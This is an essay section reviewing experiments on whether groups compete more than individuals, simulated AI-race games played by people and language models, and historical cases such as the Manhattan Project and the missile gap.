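Most of these experiments use a prisoner's dilemma. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) describes a typical version, in which students earn credits that they can exchange for a reward. The table shows what a person earns.

| | Other side cooperates | Other side competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Own side cooperates** | 60 | 20 |
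| **Own side competes** | 80 | 40 |

A person always earns 20 credits more by competing than by cooperating, but everyone earns more if both sides cooperate than if both compete. In the group version, each member receives the amount shown, so joining a group does not change what a person stands to gain.

*Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of groups and individuals playing the same game and found that groups were generally more competitive. The gap was larger when the conflict of interest was severe, when group members decided jointly instead of separately, and when the two sides could talk freely to each other. Conversation greatly reduces competition between individuals, but groups trust each other's assurances less. The gap was smaller when the experimenters had the opponent answer cooperation with cooperation and competition with competition.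 A group gains little by exploiting an opponent that will retaliate, so this suggests that groups respond to incentives even when they are more competitive than individuals.

Wildschut and Insko's own recent replication tested 398 British students. Overall, 74 percent of students in groups competed, compared with 63 percent of those playing as individuals. The difference was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had not preregistered their analysis. But the groups were about as weak as groups can be, because students chose alone, never spoke to their supposed teammates, and knew only that a majority vote would decide for everyone.

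The experiment also varied power, which Niebuhr thought made groups worse. Some players had more control than their opponents over the credits that either side earned. These powerful players competed 80 percent of the time, and weaker ones 65 percent. The payoffs could explain this without any will to dominate, because the powerful player earned the same whether both sides cooperated or both competed, while the weaker player gained 20 credits from mutual cooperation. Power did not widen the gap between groups and individuals. Among powerful players, groups competed about 81 percent of the time and individuals about 79 percent. In the ordinary game, where power was equal, groups competed 69 percent of the time and individuals 43 percent. The difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant, but it goes against the prediction that power increases competition more in groups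 than in individuals.

### Fear and greed

Insko and Schopler thought that groups were greedier and more fearful than individuals. In this research, greed means wanting to profit from the other side's cooperation, and fear means expecting the other side to try to profit from yours. Either is a reason to compete in a prisoner's dilemma, so researchers can't tell them apart using the ordinary game.

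One way to test for greed separately from fear is to give a player nothing to fear. In an experiment by Schopler, Insko and others, which Wildschut and Insko describe, one side's earnings did not depend on the other side at all. It could take 42 instead of 33, but doing so reduced the other side's earnings by 30. Groups were still more competitive than individuals, and the gap was not significantly different from the one in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Greed therefore seems to be part of the explanation.

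The dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another, also removes fear, but its results are mixed. Charness and Sutter, in *Suggested further reading*, report that groups of three gave almost 40 percent less than individuals in one experiment. An earlier experiment found that pairs were no less generous than individuals. Kugler, Kausel and Kocher (2012), in *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?*, report that the results may differ because the groups of three talked by computer, while the pairs met face to face and had to collect their payment in front of everyone.

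Kugler and another team also compared the prisoner's dilemma with two games that each contain only one of the motives. In the stag hunt, a player has a reason to compete only if it fears that the other will. In Chicken, each player does best by competing if the other gives way, but both get their worst result if both compete. A player that expects its opponent to compete should therefore give way, which leaves greed as the only reason to compete. In this unpublished study, groups competed more than individuals in all three games. The difference was similar in the stag hunt and Chicken, and larger in the prisoner's dilemma, which combines the two motives.

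People may behave differently because they belong to a group or because they are facing one. Wildschut, Insko and Pinter (2007), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity as a joint function of acting as a group*, separated the two effects. They seated people in threes and either let each person choose separately or had a majority vote decide for all three. They also varied whether participants believed the other side was choosing separately or by vote. People competed least when neither side voted and most when both did. When only one side voted, the results fell in between, and which side voted made no significant difference.

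Niebuhr's argument explains why people compete more when they belong to a group. Pride isn't needed to explain why players also compete more against a group, because groups do compete more and a sensible opponent would allow for that. This second effect is less certain, however, since Kugler and colleagues note that two other studies found no sign that players cared whether their opponent was a group.

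### Whether groups are just better at the game

Economists have a simpler explanation, which is that groups see their own interests more clearly than individuals do. Anyone who cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is either being generous or misunderstanding the game, and a group has several people to work out the rules and correct each other's mistakes. If that is why groups compete more, the discontinuity effect is evidence that game theory describes groups well.

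Plenty of evidence suggests that groups reason better than individuals. Charness and Sutter (2012), in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, conclude that biases, cognitive limitations and social considerations influence groups less than individuals. In one game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is the one closest to two-thirds of the average. If everyone reasons far enough ahead, they all choose 0. Groups and individuals start with similar numbers, but groups move towards 0 faster in later rounds. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) describes another experiment, in which people read about a former student activist called Linda. In early research, 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Pairs make this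 mistake less often than individuals.

Groups also behave more selfishly when players take turns. In the centipede game, two players alternately choose to stop or pass, and the pot grows with each pass. The player that stops takes the larger share, so purely selfish players who could reason perfectly would stop at once. Individuals rarely do, but groups stop earlier than individuals. In another game, one player can send money to a second, the experimenter triples it, and the second decides how much to give back. Groups generally send and return less than individuals.

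Kugler and colleagues conclude that groups are mostly "more rational and selfish" than individuals. The evidence that groups reason better goes against Niebuhr's claim that they have less reason with which to check their impulses. But if groups really are more selfish, economists have confirmed his claim that groups care less about outsiders. A group that understands the game perfectly but cares only about its own earnings still shows collective egoism.

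Kugler and colleagues review an experiment on shared resources. Groups managed a resource with more foresight than individuals did when they had it to themselves, but they competed harder than individuals when several users drew on the same resource.

Better reasoning through discussion also cannot fully explain the effect, because Wildschut and Insko found it among students who had no discussion. The experimenters had tested everyone on the rules and corrected any mistakes. Students in groups said they cared more than individuals did about their own side's earnings and about earning more than the other side. The second aim is closer to pride, since a player who cares only about money has no interest in what the other side earns. It also best matched who competed, across groups, individuals and levels of power. But the students gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying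 a choice they had made for other reasons.

### Games in which restraint pays

The ordinary prisoner's dilemma is a poor test of whether groups are proud or merely rational, because pride and rationality would both lead a group to compete. The two explanations predict different behavior in games where a player who wants only money would often do better to cooperate.

Wolf, Insko and colleagues (2008), in *Interindividual-intergroup discontinuity in the domain of correspondent outcomes*, compared the prisoner's dilemma with three games in which the two sides' payoffs tend to rise and fall together. These were Chicken, a game resembling the choice facing the two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together, and a similar game called Leader. In the last two, groups were not significantly more competitive than individuals, and both groups and individuals took turns getting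 the result they preferred. The participants still saw themselves as two groups, so dividing people into groups was evidently not enough to make them compete.

In Chicken, groups competed more than individuals, and Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a concern with doing better than the other side. Their second experiment used two versions of Chicken that differed in how much both sides lost if both competed. When this loss was very large, groups no longer competed more than individuals. Wolf and colleagues compare this result to mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that nuclear powers will not attack each other if both would be destroyed.

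This experiment is some of the best evidence against the prediction that groups will race beyond their own interests. The groups wanted to come out ahead, but largely gave up when it became too expensive. However, the experimenters told them exactly how much they would lose if both sides competed, which left little room for self-deception. The experiment suggests that pride alone may not lead a group into an obvious disaster, but it can't show what happens when groups have to estimate the danger themselves, as AI developers do.

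Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016), in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict*, tested a game in which the only good reason to attack is fear of being attacked. Each person had 500 yen and a button. Pressing it first cost 100 yen, but it cost each person on the other side 400 yen and left them unable to strike back. If nobody pressed, everyone kept their 500 yen. In an earlier experiment, only one of 26 individuals attacked an opponent who had no button, although attacking would have left them 300 yen ahead of that opponent.

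If each side is equally likely to be faster when both attack, attacking earns more on average only if the other side is more than 40 percent likely to attack. About four in ten individuals attacked other individuals, and groups of three attacked other groups at almost the same rate, so there was no discontinuity effect. But the study's statistics imply that groups facing a single person attacked about 70 percent of the time. Individuals facing groups attacked only about a third of the time, so the groups facing them would have earned slightly more on average by holding back.

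Mifune and colleagues suggest that the groups may have wrongly expected a lone person to attack out of fear. If so, these groups overestimated how frightening they were, whereas Butterfield thought groups underestimated it. Or they may have noticed how much they had to lose, since an attack would cost the three members a total of 1,200 yen. The researchers did not ask the participants what they expected, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

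Evidence from auctions and contests is also divided. When bidders compete for something of uncertain value, the winner is often the one who overestimated its value most and so pays too much. Kugler and colleagues cite studies in which groups overbid more than individuals, and suggest that highly competitive settings can make groups less rational. Charness and Sutter describe the same evidence more cautiously, since one of these studies found significantly more overbidding in only one of four versions, and the other found no significant difference in losses. In a company takeover experiment, groups made better bids than individuals. Groups also overbid less in contests where each side spends money to improve its chance of winning a prize. These contests resemble a technology race more closely than ordinary auctions do.

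*Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* (Cooper and Kagel, 2022) is the most direct challenge to the discontinuity effect. In the study, 58 two-person teams and 104 individuals played repeated matches. In each round, each side earned 105 if both cooperated and 75 if both competed. If only one side competed, it earned 175 and the other earned 5. After every round there was a 90 percent chance of another, so a match lasted ten rounds on average. Against an opponent that cooperates until betrayed and then always competes, cooperating would earn about 1,050 over a match, while competing from the start would earn 175 + 9 × 75 = 850.

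Teams cooperated slightly less than individuals in the early matches, as the discontinuity effect would predict. Their recorded conversations show that when they competed, it was mostly because they feared the other side would. But teams learned to cooperate faster than individuals did, and in later matches they cooperated significantly more. They often began by cooperating for a few rounds to set an example, and more than half of the teams that had started by always competing switched to a cooperative approach. Teams also cooperated more steadily, partly because two teammates who disagreed about changing course usually kept doing what they had been doing. In a further version, one partner made all the decisions without hearing from the other, and the results were much like those for individuals, so discussion between teammates seems to explain why teams behaved differently.

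These results support the view that groups are good at working out what is in their interest, even when that is cooperation. They also suggest that some of the competitiveness in earlier experiments arose because groups had too little time to learn. But the teams learned over several matches, each against a new opponent. Developers racing to build a decisive AI may get only one match, so the early distrust would matter more than what they might have learned later.

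### Pressure from one's own side

A group can compete more than its members would individually, even if none of them becomes more selfish. In one experiment, members of three-person groups each chose privately how to play a prisoner's dilemma, then discussed it as a group. Groups competed 91 percent of the time when two of the three members had wanted to compete, but cooperated only 48 percent of the time when two had wanted to cooperate.

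Competitive members influence a group's choice more than their numbers would suggest. Suppose 40 percent of people would compete on their own, and groups of three form at random. If the majority always prevailed, about 35 percent of the groups would compete. With the success rates from the experiment, and assuming that unanimous groups stick to their choice, about 55 percent would compete.

Members who argue for competing may have the better argument, since competing earns more in this game. But Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015) think members also feel obliged to favour their own side. In *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, they quote Niebuhr on the conflict between individual and group morality, then test whether people compete more when they expect to answer to their group.

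Each student talked by video for a minute with a student on the other side of the laboratory, then played one round against that student. Some played as individuals, and others belonged to groups of three who would share their earnings equally. Half of the individuals and half of the group members expected to meet the people on their own side afterwards to discuss their choices. The rest expected their choices to remain private.

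| Share of choices that were competitive | Individuals | Group members |
|---|---|---|
| Choice stays private | 17% | 26% |
| Expect to discuss it with own side | 14% | 50% |

Only the second row shows a significant gap. Group members were more likely than individuals to think that the people on their side wanted them to compete, and this belief predicted their choices only if they expected to face those people later. Better understanding of the game can't easily explain the result, because teammates couldn't discuss the game before choosing. Personal greed can't easily explain it either, because a group member would keep only a third of any extra money. The researchers acknowledge that it can be rational to please people one is about to meet.

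The finding needs replication because all the students were women, the key difference was only just statistically significant, and the 236 participants reported don't match the 137 pairs implied by the paper's statistics. Pinter, Insko and colleagues found a similar result in *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, where leaders who had to answer to their group were more competitive than individuals.

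These results suggest that accountability may not always restrain a group. An AI company's chief executive may answer to a board, shareholders and staff, all of whom belong to the company's own side. If they expect the company to win, answering to them could make the chief executive more reckless. If they want it to slow down, as the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said they did, the same pressure could encourage restraint. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart cite an earlier study of bargaining between groups, in which accountability made negotiators from individualistic backgrounds more competitive and those from collectivist backgrounds more cooperative.

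Concern for other people can also make a group more competitive, as Niebuhr argued about patriotism. Wildschut and Insko report that people who are prone to guilt compete less when they play as individuals, but compete more against other groups when experimenters draw their attention to their own group's interests. Charness and Sutter describe a stag hunt in which some players chose for a partner as well as themselves. About a third of players changed their behaviour when they had this responsibility, and nearly 90 percent of those switched to the safer move of not cooperating, which protects the partner in case the other side doesn't cooperate.

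### How far the results carry

Most of the participants in these experiments were students playing for small sums. Cooper and Kagel's participants earned about $45 each on average, and those of Wildschut, van Horen and Hart received an extra £1 from the game. Researchers have also found the effect in the Netherlands and Japan, in diaries of everyday life and in the trading of folded paper figures, so it is not confined to American students or to games with a table of payoffs. But even the paper-folding groups had little in common with a company whose staff have spent years on a project and own shares in it.

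It is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate the problem. A group of strangers has no flag, founder or mission, and little time to develop pride in itself. Niebuhr would expect the effect to be stronger in a real nation or company, where members see its success as their own. But the experiments also leave out most of what restrains real groups, such as the contracts companies sign and the power of governments to inspect and punish them. They rarely include critics with any standing in the group, such as a safety team that can delay a product, so they provide little evidence about whether such critics could stop a group from competing or would be outvoted.

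## What people and AI models do in simulated races

Most of the experiments that compared groups with individuals used games that had no leader. In a race, one side can pull ahead and the other can see it. If the incentive models describe people well, racers should take fewer risks when the danger is greater, and should respond to a rival's last move only if it changes their own prospects. If rivals are driven by fear, as Butterfield described, they should pay more attention to each other than to the danger.

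### A race for a £2 prize

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and included 338 of them in the main analysis. Each player acted for a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe step, which moved them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moved them forward by 1.5. They could see each other's earlier choices and positions. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2.

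An unsafe step also earned 1.4 points more than a safe one, whatever the rival did. But at the end, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Under the 60 percent maximum, a winner whose steps were half unsafe had a 30 percent chance of a setback. Losers ran no such risk, and one player's setback did not hurt the other, so the game did not model a shared catastrophe.

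Domingos and Han's formulas give the points that players can expect if they never change their choice:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At 10 percent, unsafe steps give a higher payoff whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 percent, this simplified race is a trust game. At 60 percent, a player should stay safe only if they are at least 68 percent sure that the rival will too, while at 90 percent they need to be only 3 percent sure.

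Real players can also change strategy during a race. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player who takes one unsafe step in a nine-round race wins by half a step. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, that one step carries only a 10 percent risk and is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie. Unconditional safety is therefore never an equilibrium, and players who want a safe race have to be willing to respond to unsafe steps.

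### More attention to the rival than to the risk

After the first round, players chose unsafe steps 64 percent of the time when a winner's maximum risk of losing everything was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. Domingos and Han had predicted in a preregistered plan that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. A winner who took unsafe steps 56 percent of the time had about a 34 percent chance of losing everything at the 60 percent maximum and a 50 percent chance at the 90 percent maximum.

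They had also registered a prediction about people's attitudes to risk. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. Those who chose riskier gambles were no more likely to take unsafe steps.

These results count against simple incentive models, in which players weigh the danger accurately and act on it. But people may have taken some account of the danger, since they took more unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 10 percent than when it was 60 or 90 percent. Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version after seeing how people behaved in the other two. About 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version and 43 percent in the 90 percent version. Once the researchers adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference in unsafe steps was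 no longer statistically significant. Some players may also have treated 60 and 90 percent as much the same because only £2 was at stake.

The findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses that Domingos and Han ran after their main predictions had failed. Players were more likely to choose an unsafe step if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, the coefficient was about 0.6, which multiplies the odds of an unsafe step by 1.8. For a player who had just played safe and otherwise had an even chance of choosing an unsafe step, the chance would be about 65 percent after the opponent chose one.

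The registered statistical method, which gives each pair its own baseline, produced a smaller coefficient of 0.28, just short of statistical significance. That method may understate the effect, because a separate baseline for each pair hides some of the similarity between its players. The experimenters matched strangers at random, so any similarity probably arose because the players were responding to each other.

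The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, the odds of choosing an unsafe step were about a third higher for a player who was one step behind than for a player who was level. This result was only just significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just taken an unsafe step, those who were ahead were if anything slightly more likely to take another. But players get ahead by taking unsafe steps, so the leaders include many of the people most inclined to take risks, which could hide a real effect of falling behind.

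Players took more unsafe steps when the rival had taken one, which fits Butterfield's account better than greed. A greedy player should be most tempted when the rival is playing safe, because a small lead is then enough to win the prize. The immediate gain cannot explain the difference, because it was 1.4 points whether the rival had played safe or not.

The final payoffs might explain some of this, however. A player who expects to lose can take unsafe steps without risk and collect the extra points. At the 90 percent maximum, someone who plays safe once and then copies an always-unsafe rival comes second by half a step and earns about 17 points, compared with 7 for being unsafe from the start. Players can therefore copy a rival to earn more points as well as out of fear. Domingos and Han asked players for their reasons afterwards but did not publish the answers.

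### How copying can sustain a race

To interpret the results, Domingos and Han modeled a population in which players copy strategies that earn more. The model has four strategies: one always plays safe, one always plays unsafe, and two copy the opponent's last move after a first step that is either safe (Conditionally Safe) or unsafe (Conditionally Antisocial Safe).

When both players copy each other's previous move, their first moves determine the rest of the race. If both start safe or both start unsafe, they continue that way, and if they start differently, they take turns being unsafe. A race can therefore continue because each player is responding to the other's unsafe moves, even if both would have played safe in response to safe moves.

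When players in the model strongly favour better-paid strategies, the most common strategy is "always unsafe" at the 10 percent level, the unsafe-starting copier at 60 percent and the safe-starting copier at 90 percent. The model's share of unsafe steps falls from about 98 percent at the middle level to 2 percent at the highest, whereas the share among real people did not change.

Domingos and Han got closer to the real results by adding random changes of strategy and making players respond much less to earnings. With their best-fitting settings, a player who compares two strategies 50 points apart adopts the better one only 62 percent of the time. They chose the strategies and these settings after seeing the data, so the fit is not an independent test. Still, it suggests that payoffs influenced people much less than the incentive models assume.

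### The same race with AI players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, put seven large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into the same race. Each model played against copies of itself at all three risk levels, producing 60 records of play per model. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe steps ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. The share was 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for its Claude Opus 5.

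The table compares people and five of the AIs with the population model in which players strongly favour better-paid strategies.

| Share of unsafe steps | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
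| Population model | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The three Gemini models took more unsafe steps than people did but responded more to the danger. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, taking almost only unsafe steps when the danger was 10 percent and almost none when it was 90 percent. Its overall rate of 33 percent implies that it also played safe at 60 percent. It therefore raced when the payoffs favoured racing and held back when both sides would do better that way. Playing against a copy of itself made this easier, because a cautious AI never faced a reckless rival.

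Pham and colleagues also trained a program to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The opponent's last move accounted for 48 percent of the weight in the predictions for people, 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, and only 4 percent for GPT-5-nano. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the players accounted for 44 percent. People also varied much more in how they played. The researchers sorted the records into eleven patterns of play, all of which appeared among the human players, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

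In races between three, four or five copies of the same model, GPT-5-nano took unsafe steps 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither shows the steady increase in danger that the precipice model usually predicts as teams are added. This is a weak test, though, because adding players also changed the payoffs in each round.

The AIs' behaviour depended heavily on how the experimenters described their role. When Pham and colleagues told an AI that it was playing a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one, unsafe steps rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. It is also unclear how well the AIs understood the race. In a separate check, a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The researchers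 did not report the same check for the seven main models, so this result may not apply to them.

AI models also differed from one another in *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models one-off dilemmas in high-stakes settings, including an arms race in autonomous weapons. Claude Opus 4.5 made the choice that was best for both sides together in 98 percent of prisoner's dilemmas, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in only 2 percent. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 18 percent of prisoner's dilemmas and 85 percent of stag hunts, roughly as expected, since the incentives favor cooperation more in stag hunts. Claude Opus 4.5 went against those incentives, cooperating less often in stag hunts (70 percent) than in prisoner's dilemmas.

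### What AI players can reveal about pride

AI players may not work as a comparison group that lacks human pride, because language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including boasts, war memoirs and business advice. An AI playing an ambitious executive may be imitating the pride the experiment was meant to exclude. So even if AI players, which have had no childhood and have no career to protect, race as hard as people, this would not show that pride is unnecessary to explain a race.

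Restraint is also hard to interpret, because a lack of pride is only one of several possible explanations. Companies train their AIs to avoid harmful behaviour, and the experiment labelled one of the options "unsafe". GPT-5-nano may have avoided that option because of its name, without working out whether it was advantageous.

The population model shows more clearly that a race can happen without pride, because its strategies are simple rules that neither have nor imitate feelings. The AI results are more useful as evidence that incentives alone do not determine behaviour. At the 10 percent level, under the same rules and payoffs, 12 percent of one AI's steps were unsafe, compared with 100 percent of another's. Training, understanding and the wording of the instructions could all contribute to such a difference. Human players also bring habits and beliefs to a race, possibly including pride,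 but showing that pride plays a part would require separate evidence.

### Spending too much to win

The human players in these races acted alone, so their choices are not a direct test of collective egoism. Economists have compared individuals and groups in contests for a prize, where each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending and no side gets its spending back.

In the version in *Strategic Thinking in Contests* (Bruner, Cox and colleagues, 2019), two players compete for 8 tokens. In equilibrium, each spends 2 and has an even chance of winning, for an expected profit of 2. A player who spent 3 while the other spent 2 would win 60 percent of the time, but their expected profit would fall to 1.8.

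Real players usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) found a median excess of 72 percent across 30 experiments on contests between individuals. In the 8-token contest, that would mean each player spending 3.44 tokens, which would reduce each player's expected profit from 2 tokens to 0.56 without making either more likely to win.

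Some of this excess seems to come from wanting to win for its own sake. Bruner and colleagues cite experiments in which more than 40 percent of people spent money to win a prize worth nothing. In their own study of 188 students, players exchanged messages with a teammate before bidding. Those whose messages stressed winning without mentioning the cost tended to bid more, both for the team and on their own. This looks like pride, although they also report an experiment in which people bid about as much against a robot as against a person. Impulsive players and those who misunderstood the rules also tended to overspend, so pride is at most part of the explanation.

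The excess is larger in some group contests. *Intergroup Conflict and Intra-group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2010) compared individuals with groups whose members each decided how much to spend. Each member pays for their own spending but the whole group benefits, so selfish members should leave the spending to each other, and the group should spend no more in total than a lone player. Groups spent much more than individuals, who already spent more than the equilibrium amount. Spending rose further when members could punish one another. *Behavior in Group Contests* (Sheremeta, 2015) reports that spending in this experiment and a similar one with groups of four reached up to five times the predicted level.

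Sheremeta also found that most predictions about the direction of change are correct. For example, people spend more when the side that spends most is certain to win, or when a group shares its prize according to what each member contributed. Incentive models can therefore help predict the effect of a new rule even if they badly underestimate how hard people compete.

In a later experiment, Abbink, Brandts and colleagues (2012) attributed the spending to parochial altruism, which combines generosity towards one's own group with hostility towards outsiders. Sheremeta thinks the evidence is mixed, because experiments find the generosity more reliably than the hostility. Generosity alone would be enough to produce Niebuhr's paradox of patriotism.

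Sheremeta and Zhang's *Can Groups Solve the Problem of Over-Bidding in Contests?* found the opposite of Abbink and colleagues' result, with groups bidding 25 percent less than individuals. Their groups were pairs who could discuss a joint bid, whereas in the 2010 experiment each member decided separately how much to contribute. This may explain the difference, since discussion gives a group a chance to notice that it is wasting money, while separate contributions can add up without anyone choosing the total. Companies make both kinds of decision, for example when a board debates a budget and engineers each decide whether to work through the weekend. These experiments support Niebuhr's explanation that group selfishness comes from individual impulses compounding better than his explanation that groups are weak at reasoning collectively.

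## Whether racers see their rivals accurately

In the experimental races, players could see exactly how far their rival had moved, but governments and companies have to estimate a rival's progress, often from little information. Models of races usually assume these estimates are right on average, whereas Niebuhr expected groups to make mistakes that suit them.

Self-serving mistakes about a rival could go in either direction. A proud nation might underrate its rivals because it likes to think it is ahead, while an air force that wants more missiles gains if its government overrates those rivals. If both mistakes count as self-serving, no evidence could count against Niebuhr's view. A fair test therefore has to consider who made an estimate and what they stood to gain from it.

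An exaggerated estimate may also be an honest mistake. Or a government may correctly think a rival's weapon is unlikely and still prepare for it as a hedge. Suppose that facing a German atomic bomb without having one would be 20 times as bad as paying for an unnecessary bomb project. If the project would remove that danger, it is worth starting when the chance of a German bomb is above 5 percent. A government that is only hedging should stop once the danger has passed, but one that believes in the threat because the belief is convenient may go on believing it.

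### The fear of a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. According to the Nuclear Museum, many people thought Germany might be up to two years ahead in building a nuclear weapon. Scientists who had left Europe, including Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, were especially worried. Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, and Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product, as Belfield notes in *Are you really in a race?* (2022).

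Germany decided against a similar effort in June 1942. Its armaments minister, Albert Speer, and its physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the labour and raw materials. Belfield adds that Heisenberg could not guarantee that a chain reaction would not ignite the atmosphere. Even so, the historian Mark Walker argues in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* that the German research was a real weapons programme and that its scientists knew what they were doing. The Americans were right that Germany was working on a bomb, but they overestimated how far and how fast the work was going.

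*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how American scientists first gathered what they could about Germany's atomic work through their contacts in Europe. In the summer of 1943, the government put General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, in charge of all atomic intelligence. By November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the head of Groves's Alsos intelligence mission, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

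Honest uncertainty and a sensible hedge explain the early years well. Preston (2017) attributes the Allied effort to uncertainty combined with fear of the worst case. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) warns against mistaken races but still judges that the scientists were right to press for the bomb in 1942, given what they knew. Groves also sent people to find out whether the German threat was real, which he would have had little reason to do if he had wanted only an excuse to build a bomb.

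According to a popular history, Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), Britain did not tell the Americans when it learned in 1942 that Germany had given up on a bomb. The British wanted to protect their sources and had fallen out with the Americans over nuclear research, and some officials worried that the news would weaken the resolve of Allied scientists. If this is accurate, the Americans were honestly mistaken about the German program, but their mistake suited some of the British officials who could have corrected it.

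### Why almost everyone stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, had joined the project because he wanted to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In an essay reprinted by the Nuclear Museum as *Rotblat Account*, he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of that year, Rotblat could see that Germany had abandoned its project, so he asked to leave. According to Belfield, no other scientist resigned for this reason. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, produced a file accusing Rotblat of spying. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

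Rotblat later asked why others had stayed when Germany had been their main motive too. Most often, they said they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought all these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Rotblat was a dissenter recalling events forty years later, but other evidence supports his account. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that the physicist Richard Feynman, when asked about his part in the project, said ruefully that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

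Byers also quotes Groves's record of a conversation with the undersecretary of war in March 1945. Groves said that backing away from using the bomb would make "a complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would remove "the race element" but not the need to go ahead.

If the bomb project had been only a hedge against Germany, it would have ended by then. But continuing was not necessarily irrational, because the United States was still at war with Japan and the government had already spent much of what the bomb would cost. A military committee had favoured a Japanese target as early as May 1943, so the war with Japan was not an excuse officials came up with after the German threat had gone.

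Niebuhr's account fits other parts of the story better. Groves worried about reputations, and many scientists stopped asking what the work was for. Security officers treated a man with a moral objection as a possible traitor, much as Niebuhr said nations treat their critics. None of this depended on a false belief about Germany. By the end of 1944, the project's leaders saw their rival accurately, but this changed little about what they did.

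### The missile gap

The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November, a panel advising President Eisenhower warned in the Gaither Report that the United States was falling behind in missiles. If the Soviets had enough ICBMs, they could destroy most American bombers on the ground and prevent the United States from striking back.

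Belfield takes most of his figures from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the problem at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. In the summer of 1958, the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs, possibly by 1959 and almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, with thousands to follow. The Army and Navy disagreed, but the government paid them little attention. In 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four, all at one site, when the United States had about forty.

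American analysts' overestimate of Soviet missile numbers can easily be explained as a plain mistake. The Soviet Union was a closed country, and its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that it was turning out missiles "like sausages". The Soviets probably could have built hundreds, and the analysts, who believed the Soviet Union was bent on world conquest, wrongly assumed that it would.

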